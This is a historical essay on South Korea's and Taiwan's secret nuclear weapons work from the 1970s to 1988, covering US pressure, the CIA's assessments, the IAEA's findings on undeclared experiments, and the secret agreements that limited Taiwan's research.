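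## Did South Korea's weapons work end in 1976?

Histories of Park's program disagree about when it ended. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, drew on newly released foreign ministry papers and dated its end to early 1976, when Seoul gave up the French plant. But Park did not suspend Project 890, the military program that would have used the plant's plutonium, until December 1976. Some of its staff continued related work afterward. Scientists at a state institute experimented with separating plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, both times without telling inspectors.

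### What Park suspended

*South Korea: Nuclear Developments and Strategic Decisionmaking*, a CIA study from June 1978 that Hayes and Moon quote at length, is the fullest source on the suspension. After American officials told senior Blue House staff and cabinet ministers directly that the program threatened the alliance, Park halted the design of nuclear warheads, the search for reprocessing technology and the work on missiles. The officials' warning went further than the reactor threat of 1975 and is consistent with the one Rumsfeld reportedly gave in May 1976.

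The CIA's analysts thought Park's decision owed a good deal to the poor performance of the Agency for Defense Development and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb, as well as to US pressure. Hayes and Moon give most weight to American shows of support, such as sending warships and flying B-52 bombers on daily practice runs after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border village of Panmunjom in August 1976. Park was therefore giving up a project that was going badly, at a time when the United States looked more dependable than it had for years.

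According to the CIA, opposition also grew inside Park's government from late 1975, as officials in the foreign ministry, the Economic Planning Board and the state electricity company argued that the agency's work endangered the alliance. The CIA's analysts counted O Won-chol, the Blue House secretary responsible for heavy industry and defence production, among these critics, but they may have misread him. Sung Gul Hong, a scholar cited by Hayes and Moon, describes O as an organiser of the program who split the work between two institutes in the hope of hiding it from the Americans. O later said that in 1972 he gave Park a paper concluding that South Korea should develop plutonium bombs. A colleague who had drafted the paper confirmed this, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*.

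Whether O opposed the bomb matters because Park put him in charge of reorganising nuclear research after the suspension. His appointment was a sign of real retreat if he had opposed it, but if he had helped to run the program, Park may simply have wanted tighter control over whatever remained. The CIA's analysts reported that Seoul had no written study of the question, so they either had not heard of O's paper or did not count it.

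### What carried on

In 1976 the government created the Korean Nuclear Fuel Development Institute to take over reprocessing from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the civilian body that had ordered the French plant. In 1977, at American insistence, Seoul restricted the new institute to testing used fuel rods and forbade it to reprocess them. Without that restriction, the institute could have continued the same work under a new name. Nuclear researchers turned to making uranium fuel and parts for reactors. Some reprocessing skills probably survived, since testing used rods also requires shielding and remote handling.

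The warhead designers stayed at the Agency for Defense Development and moved to conventional high explosives. CIA analysts noted that this expertise would help if Seoul resumed the nuclear program. South Korea had bought some of the equipment for testing implosion systems, but the analysts were not certain where it was.

Work on missiles most clearly continued after 1976. Since 1974 the engineers had been working on White Bear, a surface-to-surface version of the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile. When Washington opposed the sale of an American propellant plant, the agency bought the manufacturing technology from a French company, but American officials made it accept limits of 180 kilometres on the missile's range and 440 kilograms on its warhead. The agency had built no prototype by December 1976. It got permission to resume in September 1977 and began test firings in April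 1978, from a test site reportedly given the cover name of a meteorological observation centre. The CIA thought the tests were partly for show. The engineers wanted Park to approve a missile with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres, well over the agreed limit, for about 1985.

A missile of this kind had a conventional use, because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and the South wanted to threaten Pyongyang in return. It would also have suited a nuclear warhead. The CIA had no specific information about the warhead South Korea might build, so its analysts inferred the design from the missile. They expected an implosion device of 300 to 350 kilograms, plus about 100 kilograms for the casing, fuzes and power supply, with a yield of up to 20 kilotons. The American weight limit would not have ruled out a warhead that heavy. The range limit did not put Pyongyang out of reach either, since even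 an unmodified Nike Hercules could hit it from south of the border.

After a "careful search of all available information", the analysts reported no evidence that South Korea was designing nuclear weapons, making parts for them, stockpiling bomb material or trying to acquire reprocessing or enrichment technology. These negative findings deserve some weight. The CIA knew the agency well enough to describe its internal feuds, the chemistry of its rocket propellant and the directorates to which the missile engineers belonged, so it would probably have noticed a warhead team of fifty people.

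The analysts were less sure about lasers. South Korea had bought laser systems that suggested a small start on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with light that acts on only one isotope. Seoul had shown no interest in the methods commercial fuel producers used, which raised suspicion of a military purpose. The analysts presumably thought a few lasers did not amount to an attempt to acquire an enrichment capability.

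Hayes and Moon describe South Korea's work after 1976 as continued proliferation activity. That description fits what some participants wanted. The CIA reported that many planners, especially at the Agency for Defense Development, thought self-defence might eventually require nuclear weapons. But the research institutes had little success getting their proposed projects approved, and South Korea had no way to obtain plutonium. Even without the American and Canadian vetoes, it would have had to build a reprocessing plant itself, and diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of discovery. The CIA analysts wrote that the leadership tolerated the remaining work because it kept "Seoul's options open" without committing the country to nuclear weapons.

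### Carter and the public argument

Jimmy Carter campaigned for president in 1976 on withdrawing American troops from South Korea. Within a week of taking office in January 1977, he ordered a plan for removing the American nuclear weapons there too. In May he ordered one brigade to leave by the end of 1978 and all ground forces to leave by 1981 or 1982, according to the chronology in the Wilson Center's *The Carter Chill* (2013). The Air Force would stay, but Park now faced a larger version of Nixon's withdrawal.

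Nuclear weapons became a public subject in 1977. In March General John Vessey, the American commander in Korea, said that the South might develop them if it felt unable to defend itself. From May the South Korean press carried a series of speeches, given by officials or with official approval, about acquiring nuclear weapons or the option to build them. The CIA later concluded that the government wanted to reassure its own people and make Carter reconsider. It found no sign of a genuine debate about building a bomb, or of new research toward one. This reading is plausible, because a government that had secretly restarted its program would have had good reason to keep quiet.

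American officials still worried about a real revival of the program. The administration's first review of Korea policy covered South Korea's "nuclear intentions" and its attempts to get advanced missile technology. In August 1977 CIA analysts warned that a sharp break with Washington over nuclear weapons could lead Park to resume the program. They expected that a complete withdrawal of American nuclear weapons would strengthen his determination to become militarily self-reliant.

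The only known change in the work itself came in September 1977, when South Korea resumed missile development. The first 1,000 American troops left that month, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. Carter abandoned the withdrawal in 1979, but South Korea remained interested in missiles. That August a member of Congress, Anthony Beilenson, wrote to the secretary of state that Seoul had acquired drawings, instructions and some assembly equipment for the Atlas Centaur rocket from firms in Los Angeles. Hayes and Moon put the rocket's range at 8,000 kilometres, and they do not know how Washington responded to the letter.

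### What Chun closed

On 26 October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence service, Kim Jae-kyu, assassinated Park. A rumour spread in South Korea that the CIA had arranged the killing to stop the nuclear weapons program. Hayes and Moon point out that this is hard to reconcile with the agency's fairly relaxed assessment of the program the year before.

General Chun Doo-hwan, who had seized power by 1980, ended most of the work Park had left. In 1981 he shrank KAERI and renamed it the Korea Advanced Energy Research Institute, dropping the word "atomic". He also scrapped the missile project and what remained of the weapons program. Historians often explain this as a trade. In Hayes and Moon's account, Chun had come to power violently and was desperate for recognition and support from Ronald Reagan's administration, so he gave up the programs and secured some American backing for his dictatorship.

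The timing fits, because Reagan took office in January 1981. But Hayes and Moon quote no document in which Chun offers the closures or American officials ask for them. They also suggest that Reagan's renewed commitment to defend South Korea had reassured Seoul. In that case, Chun gave up programs he no longer thought he needed, and no bargain was necessary.

According to O Won-chol, Park kept the confidential files on Project 890 in his personal safe, and they passed to Chun's government in 1980. O later looked for them in the National Archives but could not find them. He suspects that Chun handed them to the United States, but the Wilson Center notes that no proof has surfaced.

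Chun had little weapons work left to trade for American recognition, because warhead design had stopped more than four years before he reorganised KAERI. He could offer an end to the missile project, a smaller nuclear institute and some assurance that he would not revive Project 890. American officials may well have welcomed these, but there is no good evidence that they made them a condition of recognising him.

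### The experiments disclosed in 2004

Chun's closures did not stop all sensitive research. In February 2004 an additional protocol to South Korea's safeguards agreement took effect, requiring the government to declare more of its nuclear activities and giving inspectors wider access. That year Seoul admitted to a series of experiments it had never reported. Most of the details come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the agency's governing board in November.

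The earliest experiment began under Park and ran from 1979 to 1981. Scientists tested a chemical method of enriching uranium, using 700 grams of uranium oxide powder. Their stated purpose was to see whether the method could produce reactor fuel with 3 percent uranium-235. They reached 0.72 percent, barely above the natural level.

The plutonium experiment started in July 1981. KAERI made a small assembly of five fuel rods containing about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium (uranium with most of its uranium-235 removed) and sent it to a research reactor in Seoul. After 82 days of irradiation, staff moved it to a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the assembly in acid and treated part of the solution with a version of PUREX, the standard reprocessing method, which uses a solvent to extract uranium and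 plutonium. They then tried to purify the plutonium.

Seoul said that the scientists obtained only a mixed solution containing less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. It estimated that 0.7 grams had formed in the assembly in total. Many accounts also cite this larger figure, and the Arms Control Association's article *IAEA* wrongly gives it as the amount separated. The IAEA judged that the true total was of the same order and that about 98 percent of the plutonium was plutonium-239. Such purity would suit a bomb, but any brief irradiation produces it. The inspectors thought the equipment was rudimentary, though capable of recovering small amounts of pure plutonium.

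South Korea told the IAEA about the irradiation but hid what followed. On 31 May 1982, after the scientists had dissolved the assembly, an official inventory still listed it as being in the reactor. In September 1983 the government reported it as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated. These false records are more troubling than the quantity of plutonium, because scientists could have done the experiment out of curiosity and still reported it honestly. In 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the hot cells. They raised the matter with Seoul in December 1999, but the government admitted the experiment only in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding.

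The laser work came later, in the first half of 2000. In this method, scientists heat uranium metal into a vapour and use lasers to strip an electron from only the uranium-235 atoms, which an electric field can then pull aside. KAERI used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal in three such experiments and obtained about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The enrichment averaged 10.2 percent and reached 77 percent at most. Given the average, only a small part of the 200 milligrams can have been enriched to 77 percent, the figure newspapers stressed.

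The uranium metal came from a stock of about 154 kilograms that two laboratories had made in the 1980s without reporting it. Inspectors could verify the 133 kilograms that remained, but they could not confirm how much had originally been produced because KAERI had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

None of this work came close to producing a weapon. A bomb needs 15 to 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or about 7 to 10 kilograms of plutonium, according to Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium*. South Korea had produced less than a seventy-thousandth of the lower uranium figure, and its average enrichment was far too low for a bomb. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* adds that military-scale enrichment would have required much larger equipment than KAERI had.

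The IAEA concluded that the quantities were not significant but that the nature of the work and the failure to report it were "a matter of serious concern". It found no indication that the undeclared experiments had continued. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a weapons program, a broader claim than the agency's. On 26 November the governing board repeated the "serious concern" but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* cites diplomats as saying that Washington had wanted the Council to take up the case as a precedent for dealing with Iran.

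### Did the government know?

Seoul said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge or permission. It attributed the plutonium experiment to scientific curiosity. It said that the laser experiments were part of a project on separating the isotopes of other elements, such as gadolinium, and that only KAERI's president had approved them. KAERI did not tell the science ministry about the uranium until late June 2004, and the Nautilus Institute suspects that KAERI had hoped to conceal so small an amount. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz, 2004) gives Seoul's account some support, because it found that the country's laser research since the early 1980s had aimed at industrial, medical and civilian nuclear uses.

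A diplomat close to the IAEA told the Arms Control Association that more senior officials had probably known about the laser experiments. He pointed to the fourteen government scientists who took part, the cost of the equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive inspectors. The gadolinium explanation is incomplete. KAERI had studied uranium with lasers since 1990 and carried out at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, so the enrichment was not a sudden diversion at the end of another project.

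The government's conduct weakens its case. It refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material. Officials may have been repeating what KAERI told them. That excuse is harder to accept for the plutonium, because the IAEA had asked about it for more than four years before Seoul answered. Even so, the government's failure to investigate does not show that it ordered the experiment, and no one has produced such an order.

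### Which of this was a weapons program?

Project 890 was a weapons program from December 1974, when Park authorised the warhead effort, until he suspended it two years later. A military agency was designing a nuclear warhead and a missile to carry it, although Park may have wanted only the option of a bomb.

The work that continued from 1977 to 1981 was hedging. The engineers kept skills that would have sped up a later weapons program, and some hoped for one. But the CIA found no one designing a warhead, and South Korea had no source of plutonium.

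The laser enrichment in 2000 seriously breached the safeguards agreement and went against the spirit of a 1991 declaration in which the two Koreas agreed not to possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities. Nothing known about the enrichment involves the military or a weapon design. The plutonium experiment is harder to classify. It took place less than six years after the suspension, at the institute that had tried to buy the French plant, and the government's reports concealed it. It could have been a last remnant of Park's hedge. But inspectors believed that KAERI ran the experiment only once, and its staff took the equipment apart in 1984. Calling it part of a weapons program would require evidence that someone outside the laboratory wanted the results. In November 2004 the IAEA was still asking Seoul whether anyone had used the results.

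## What did Taiwan give up between 1976 and 1978, and how was it checked?

Between 1973 and 1978 Taiwan's leaders made four rounds of nuclear promises to the United States. In 1973 the foreign minister said that Taiwan would not buy a reprocessing plant. In 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop all work connected with reprocessing, and in 1977 he accepted American limits on most of Taiwan's nuclear research. In 1978, as president, he gave further assurances after the Americans discovered work on enrichment. Each round came after American officials learned of purchases or research that Taipei had not disclosed to them.

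### The first promise

In February 1973, Taiwan dropped the plant it had discussed with the West German firm UHDE. The next month Richard Sneider, a deputy assistant secretary of state and later ambassador in Seoul, thanked Victor Cheng of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council for the decision. According to the State Department's *ROC Nuclear Research* (1973), Cheng said he had first heard of the plant in December, when Americans asked him about it in Washington. He had since learned that a laboratory director had priced one in Europe for a budget proposal. His account is hard to reconcile with a report, received in Washington in January, that Taiwan had already signed a contract with UHDE.

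Sneider replied that the United States had found out from European sources and would rather hear about such purchases from Taipei. He also suggested that American experts visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities to discuss the next five years of cooperation, and Cheng welcomed the idea. The group that arrived in November also had to warn Taiwan about its new talks with Belgian and French companies.

The American team told Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan they had picked up hints that some in his government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open. They added that Taiwan could lose American nuclear cooperation if it did not remove the suspicion. Shen answered that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of a plant. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and a member of the team, was not sure. According to Burr, he would not rule out that some Taiwanese would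 push their government towards weapons work, and he advised Washington to go straight to Chiang Ching-kuo if they did.

The United States could not rely entirely on international inspectors to monitor Taiwan. After Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the IAEA came under pressure to end its remaining contacts with Taipei. Charles Van Doren of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that Taiwan belonged to the NPT, but that the IAEA's governing board would clearly not approve any new safeguards agreement with it. Anything Taiwan built or bought outside the existing agreements might therefore escape inspection unless the United States found another way to cover it.

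### Reprocessing again in 1976

In the summer of 1976, US embassies reported that Taiwan seemed to be negotiating for a reprocessing plant again. At about the same time, Rudolph Rometsch, the head of the IAEA's safeguards division, inspected the Taiwan Research Reactor and related facilities at INER, and his findings raised concern about secret reprocessing there. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, told Vice Foreign Minister Frederick Chien that any national reprocessing plant posed an unacceptable proliferation risk.

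Edward Schumacher of the *Washington Post*, who was also investigating, interviewed Rometsch. American diplomats at the IAEA then asked Rometsch what he had said. He told them he had suggested that reprocessing could eventually happen at a pilot plant, not that it was under way. Ten days later the *Post* ran the story under the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel", which claimed far more than Rometsch said he had told Schumacher. Shen complained of "wild reports", but he worded his denial about reprocessing so carefully that the State Department did not believe it.

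The department thought it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. Early in September Unger formally demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. Washington told him not to express satisfaction with any assurances he received, because it intended to keep asking questions. On 12 September Taiwan's government replied in a note that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Unger then saw Chiang, who tried to blur the issue before agreeing to stop trying to develop a pilot plant. The Taipei Times dates this pledge to 14 September. A few days later Chiang and his cabinet publicly renounced both nuclear weapons and the technology for reprocessing used fuel.

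George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, testified in secret to US senators on the matter, and they seemed satisfied with the outcome. One of them, Clifford Case, said "we've ridden the ROC [Republic of China] quite hard on this one".

In October Unger told Chiang that the monitoring would continue. Chiang offered in response to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear program. Unger advised against accepting, partly because resident Americans might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors. He preferred periodic visits by experts from several US agencies, and suggested these to Chien in November. But Taiwanese officials could prepare for a visiting team, whereas resident scientists would have seen the laboratories' daily work.

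### The fuel pond

By January 1977 INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. Kissinger, in his last days as secretary of state, had Unger protest again. Chien seemed "bewildered" and promised to look into it. A team of American experts arrived later that month to inspect the facilities. INER's leaders sat in silence for several minutes after the team explained that Washington now took a stricter view of certain kinds of research.

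The experts were concerned about heavy-water production and the "hot laboratory", the small plant for separating plutonium that Cheng had described in 1973. Unger wrote in February that their report confirmed his suspicions that Taiwan's government had apparently decided to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive and that INER was carrying out the decision. US intelligence agencies had reached a similar conclusion in 1972, but Unger now had findings from experts who had been inside the buildings.

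In March 1977 an American arms-control official in Tokyo learned that the reactor's spent-fuel pond had an exit port that was not under safeguards. His source was most likely an IAEA inspector, but censors deleted the name from the released cable. Used fuel is kept in the pond because the water cools it and shields staff from radiation. Inspectors can account for the fuel only if they know every way out of the pond and can watch or seal each one. Staff could have removed fuel through this port without the inspectors knowing. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr 2007) reports that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal the port from the IAEA. The agency's inspectors blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation rather than a weakness in the safeguards.

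Nobody had found any fuel missing. The cable, as Burr describes it, raised diversion only as a possibility, though The Diplomat later reported that inspectors had detected attempts to use spent fuel outside the reactor site. Burr also mentions deceptive practices at the reactor that suggested possible diversion, but doesn't specify them.

Chiang himself added to the suspicion by claiming that Taiwan was able to make nuclear weapons, while denying that it intended to. That spring Unger questioned one of Chiang's ministers about the statement. Within days the minister reported that Chiang saw no need to say any more on the subject.

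### The demands of March 1977

On 26 March the State Department sent Unger a script for a meeting with Chiang. He was to say that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance to a nuclear explosive research program" than to generating electricity. The Americans now wanted to change the direction of the whole program, and they asked Taiwan to accept these terms:

- Taiwan would place all its present and future nuclear facilities and materials under its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which allowed only civilian uses. This would also cover new facilities for which the IAEA's board would not approve safeguards agreements.
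- It would end all fuel-cycle activities involving or leading to material usable in weapons, and convert the facilities to other work. That ruled out enriching uranium, producing heavy water, and separating or handling plutonium or uranium-233, another isotope that can fuel a bomb.
- It would stop the Taiwan Research Reactor until the two governments had agreed on what to do with its used fuel, how to safeguard it and what research it should serve.
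- It would send all its plutonium to the United States.
- It would avoid any other program found, after consultation with Washington, to be useful for developing a nuclear explosive.

The ban on producing heavy water blocked a second reactor as well as the first. INER could already make natural-uranium fuel, so with its own heavy water it could have run another reactor of the same type without a foreign supplier.

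Unger presented the demands to Chiang on 28 March and left a formal note. Washington had also drafted the reply it wanted. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American officials told Taipei on 6 April that the exchange of notes would be a formal agreement between the two governments. Taipei accepted on 12 April, with one minor exception about notifying the IAEA that the reactor had stopped. At the end of the month, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reported that INER had orders to end its heavy-water reactor project and close the hot laboratory, and Carter wrote "Good" in the margin.

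### What actually stopped

By early May, Unger judged that Taiwan's leaders were making an honest but reluctant effort to comply. They had closed the hot laboratory, shut down the reactor and ended a reprocessing deal, apparently the one with the Dutch company. The official reason for the shutdown was routine maintenance, and only a few people at INER knew this was a cover story. Cheng, who visited Washington that month, wanted to restart the reactor once there was a plan for removing its used fuel. If the maintenance went on too long, the rest of the staff would become suspicious. The Americans asked him to be patient.

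Unger urged his colleagues to treat Cheng well because he had heard rumours of discontent among Taiwan's nuclear leaders and wanted to strengthen the moderates, who he thought included Cheng. Burr suggests that secrecy may also have helped, since Chiang had less reason to worry about public opinion if the public did not know he had given in.

An American technical team spent late May and early June discussing the details with INER's staff, including the used fuel, tighter IAEA safeguards, plutonium disposal and the dismantling of the hot laboratory. The Taiwanese officials seemed eager to comply fully. The embassy still warned against complacency, because Taiwan's security fears would keep giving some officials an argument for nuclear weapons. Within weeks the State Department sent Cheng more questions, about plutonium processing and uranium-233 separation. That summer INER also stopped separating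 plutonium from americium, a radioactive element that builds up in stored plutonium.

In 2004 Yang Chao-yie, vice-chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, gave the Taipei Times a milder account. He said that the scientists had studied plutonium's chemistry because a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides might have fuelled power stations, and that their experiments were quite different from separating plutonium for weapons. He also said that they had abandoned the experiments in the late 1970s, when Carter called for a ban on reprocessing. Yang had the date right, but he attributed the end of the work to a general American policy, when Taiwan had accepted specific demands after a confrontation. Some of the work also involved chemical separation, although INER was removing americium from plutonium it already had rather than extracting plutonium from used fuel.

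### Restarting the reactor

The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (December 1977) set Washington's conditions for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would ship all the used fuel, at its own expense, to a site the Americans chose. Until then, IAEA inspectors would measure the fuel in the pond, watch the staff move it into dry storage and seal each storage place. The staff could keep only about fifty fuel elements in the pond at a time, a quarter of the reactor's core, which reduced the amount anyone could take through an unwatched exit. A passage on further safeguards at the reactor remains classified.

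The Americans also reviewed INER's research program and approved most of it, but they restricted two activities. INER's chemists could not analyse samples of used fuel until the two governments had agreed on definitions that distinguished analysis from reprocessing, and its engineers could study a heavy-water reactor only on paper.

The United States wanted the reactor to eventually run on uranium enriched to about 20 percent, which is well below the level bombs normally need and yields less plutonium than natural uranium. Taiwan would have had to get this fuel from abroad, and the United States offered to supply it. In the meantime, INER could run the reactor on natural uranium for up to two years, or longer if both governments agreed. INER would not have to convert the reactor if research showed that doing so was impractical.

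The reactor restarted sometime in 1978, still on natural uranium. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* lists four more years of meetings. Canada agreed in April 1978 to pay for transporting 470 used fuel elements, but in September 1980 it was still agreeing only to look for the money. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government, finished a conversion plan in June 1980. INER disparaged the plan that October and proposed a partial conversion instead. Taiwan first agreed to a work plan in writing in June 1982. When American experts returned that September to check progress and offer help, nobody raised the return of the used fuel.

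By about 1980 the reactor was leaking heavy water. In an application in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a Taiwanese official asked for 4,000 kilograms of American heavy water because the reactor's parts were wearing out. Washington could have withheld the heavy water until INER converted the reactor, but the chronology does not mention any attempt to do so.

### Lasers at the Chungshan Institute

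A State Department official, probably writing in March 1978, reported "lingering suspicion" that Taiwanese scientists were still doing bomb-related work, though he was not sure they intended it for a bomb. In July another American team visited and focused on the military's Chungshan Institute. Its director, General Tang, did not want the team there and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons work. Tang was probably the T'ang Chun-po who, as vice-minister of defence, had called Chiang Kai-shek's weapons project impractical in 1966.

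The team learned of research related to laser isotope separation, the enrichment method that South Korean scientists used in 2000. It could not rule out similar work elsewhere in Taiwan.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in 1978, gave the executive branch the power to suspend nuclear exports to a government that had violated IAEA safeguards or its cooperation agreement with the United States. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance relied on this threat in a letter to Chiang. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) includes the letter and Unger's instructions for delivering it. Vance wrote that the laser work had raised "the most serious doubts" about American nuclear exports, including reactors for which Taiwan's power company was awaiting licences. He warned that another such case would force Washington to consider ending the exports.

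In his letter, Vance accepted that the status of laser research might have been unclear before the July visit, and he wrote that there had been no deliberate attempt to get around the agreement. Writing in 2007, before the letter was released, Burr thought that Chungshan might have been running a secret enrichment program. The letter suggests only research in an area that the 1977 agreement had not clearly covered, though Vance may have worded it that way to let Chiang stop the work without admitting a violation.

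Washington instructed Unger to explain that the agreement banned anything leading towards an enrichment capability, even if nobody had enriched any uranium. It wanted all laser separation work to end and asked for assurances that no one would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production at INER, at Chungshan or anywhere else, in Taiwan or abroad. INER's research seemed to comply with the agreement, but after fifteen months INER had still not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal.

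Unger had never seen Chiang so obviously annoyed. Chiang said the United States "should take the President's word" and that it was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He refused to discuss the letter and told Unger to take nuclear matters to the foreign ministry from then on.

Within a week Chiang gave Vance most of what Vance had asked for. He wrote that his government was not engaged in research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and that it had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". He denied that the work at Chungshan was connected with weapons. The sentence about research, as Burr quotes it, describes the present, but the Americans had asked what Taiwan would do in future. Chiang also renewed his invitation to American scientists to work in Taiwan for long periods, and this time Unger thought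 it was a useful idea.

State Department intelligence analysts considered the reply "highly reassuring". In a briefing from about that time, they said there was no evidence of a weapons program or of an attempt to make bomb material, although some of INER's projects needed close scrutiny. The US embassy concluded the same year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to the National Security Archive. Both judgements could be right if Taiwan was hedging, as the agencies had thought in 1972.

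### What the visiting experts could see

By 1978 the visits followed a routine. A team met ministers and the heads of the institutes, inspected facilities and held technical talks with the staff. Officials in Washington used its findings to write the next set of demands, and a later team checked what Taiwan had done about them. The 1977 notes gave the United States "unlimited access" to all Taiwan's nuclear facilities on a continuing basis, a right few governments have given another state.

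INER generally cooperated. A team that came in May 1979 to discuss the reactor's conversion, the used fuel and the institute's computers found the staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no research that worried it. Chungshan resisted. The promised access applied to nuclear facilities, so a military laboratory working with lasers or explosives could claim to fall outside it. A team that knew of one project there could not rule out others.

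The experts also needed to know where to look. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, says that Chang Hsien-yi was not an American spy in the 1970s. Many accounts assume that Chang, an INER official who left for the United States in 1988, was the CIA's informant in these years. If the paper is right, Washington probably had at least one other source.

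At the end of 1978, as the United States prepared to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, US officials worked to keep Taiwan's nuclear promises in force by drafting a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings of 1976 to 1978. In 1980, when West German firms wanted a share of Taiwan's reactor business, the Americans insisted that the same assurances cover German equipment. At a defence symposium around the turn of 1979, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons and said that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others there opposed him.

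### Gaps in the 1977 agreement

Albright and Stricker credit the 1977 agreement with temporarily halting secret weapons work and creating a strong norm against making the means to build a bomb. But they also find that it failed "on a technical level" to stop Taiwan's illicit efforts, and that its ambiguities left Taiwan room to interpret it.

One problem was that the two governments had not defined the difference between analysing used fuel and reprocessing it, which begin with the same chemistry. The Americans saw this in December 1977 and barred such analysis until definitions were agreed. Even with definitions, permission to analyse used fuel would have given INER, like its South Korean counterpart, a legitimate reason to maintain some reprocessing skills.

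The reactor was a larger problem. It kept producing plutonium while it ran on natural uranium, and the used fuel stayed on the island until it was shipped out. The IAEA's seals could reveal that the government had taken fuel but could not prevent it, so each year of delay in converting the reactor and shipping out the fuel increased the amount the government could take.

The agreement was also more specific about nuclear material than about weapon design. Taiwan later relied heavily on computer simulations and explosives tests, which need no plutonium. Only the general clause about programs useful for a nuclear explosive covered this work. Because that clause depended on consultation, it was of little use until the Americans had found out about a project.

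Secrecy also made the agreements harder to enforce. In September 1978 the State Department instructed Unger to tell Chiang that his government had to make sure all its scientists knew of the nuclear agreements and obeyed them. But the main agreement was secret, and most of INER's staff believed the reactor had closed in 1977 for maintenance. A scientist could therefore break the rules unknowingly, and an official who wanted the work to continue could claim not to have known about them.

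## How did Taiwan resume the work, and how was it shut down in 1988?

The 1977 agreement only interrupted Taiwan's weapons work. By the mid-1980s Taiwan was secretly building a plant to separate plutonium, its scientists were simulating nuclear explosions on computers, and the military planned to carry a bomb to the Chinese mainland on a new fighter aircraft. The United States shut the program down in 1988 with the help of Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, who had been a CIA informant for years.

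The most detailed account is David Albright and Andrea Stricker's 2018 book. According to Barnes & Noble's description, its sources include declassified American documents, interviews with former officials and Chang's own descriptions. Chang has also published an oral history and talked to journalists. Much of what outsiders know about the program's inner workings therefore comes from one man, who has an interest in how people remember it.

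### A bomb on demand

Taiwan wanted to be able to make a nuclear bomb quickly, but did not intend to test one or keep a stockpile. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER to be able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of the book. The military believed it could not hold out longer than that after a Chinese attack. On this timetable, scientists might have been finishing the first bomb while the island was at war.

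A few months would presumably also have been too little time for Beijing or Washington to stop Taiwan once it had decided, as The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* points out in discussing documents the National Security Archive published in 2019.

Albright and Stricker found that Taipei ruled out a full-scale test early on. The island was too small for an underground explosion, and a test over or in the sea was politically impossible. The CNN reporter Cheung writes in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that doing without a stockpile lowered the risk of exposure. It also let Taiwan's leaders deny, with some truth, that they were making nuclear weapons. They had no such excuse for the plutonium plant, which broke Chiang Ching-kuo's 1976 promise.

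It is less clear what Taiwan would have done with a bomb. Albright and Stricker found no strong nuclear strategy and no settled conditions for using a weapon. Taiwan's leaders seem to have believed that announcing they had one would deter an attack. In *Review Essay*, a hostile review of their book, Ordeman (2023) notes that the book mentions only in passing the idea of threatening a handful of mainland cities. Su Tzu-yun of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told Cheung that the government had thought of using small nuclear weapons against Chinese troops who had landed on the island. These plans call for different weapons, and the last would have meant nuclear explosions on Taiwan's own soil. Taipei may never have chosen between them.

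### What the program consisted of

Taiwan already had plutonium in the used fuel from the Taiwan Research Reactor. Under the work plan of June 1982, all of this fuel was to go to the United States, but the reactor kept running while the two sides worked out how to send it. In *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, a memorandum from the State Department's science bureau, Negroponte (1986) reported that the reactor was discharging 180 fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. That is about eleven years' worth, so most of the fuel the reactor had used since 1973 was apparently still on the island. In the early 1970s, American analysts had estimated the reactor's output at one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. At that rate, the stored rods would have held enough for ten or twenty weapons.

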